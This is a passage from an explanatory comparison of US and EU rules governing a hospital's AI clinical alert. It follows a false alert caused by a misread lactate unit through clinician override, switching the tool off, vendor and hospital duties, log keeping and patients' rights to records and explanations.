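| Hospital committee | Whatever the contract provides, plus the labelling if the alert is a regulated device | Instructions covering accuracy, limits, oversight and logs |
| Nurse or doctor | Enough to review the basis of the advice, if the vendor claims the exemption | Enough to interpret the alert and recognise its limits |
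| Patient | Their medical record, which may include the score | Their data, and the logic if the score in effect made the decision |

The nurse calls a doctor, who sees that the patient looks well and suspects a mistake. In the US hospital, the doctor can dismiss the alert because the software and the hospital's policies allow it. No general federal rule requires an override button. The law exempts decision support on the condition that doctors don't rely primarily on it, but this condition applies to the product and gives doctors no right to enforce against an employer. In the EU hospital, the vendor must have built in a way to disregard the alert, and the hospital must have given someone the authority to use it.

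The software turns out to have read a normal lactate result in the wrong unit, so other patients may be affected. The US hospital can switch the alert off because the certification rules require software to let certain users choose which decision support tools are active. ASTP/ONC proposed to keep that requirement, but for tools that use a narrower range of data. The rules don't say who in the hospital must watch for faults or when they must act. Nonalgorithmic points out that after HTI-5, no federal rule will require the developer to keep checking how a predictive tool performs after launch. That is true of tools that aren't regulated as devices. If the alert is a device, the vendor must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which can seek a recall.

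The EU hospital has clearer instructions. If it has reason to think that using the alert as directed could endanger patients, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. The vendor must monitor the product after sale and correct it, and national authorities can order it off the market. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which should help it find the other patients whose lactate the software misread.

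The patient may never hear about the false alert. Both hospitals must normally let patients see their records if they ask, and the alert may appear there. The US patient has no general federal right to learn why it fired. The EU patient could demand an explanation under the GDPR only if they showed that the score had in effect made the decision, which is difficult here because the doctor overruled it. Both patients can refuse antibiotics, but neither can require the hospital to switch the alert off.
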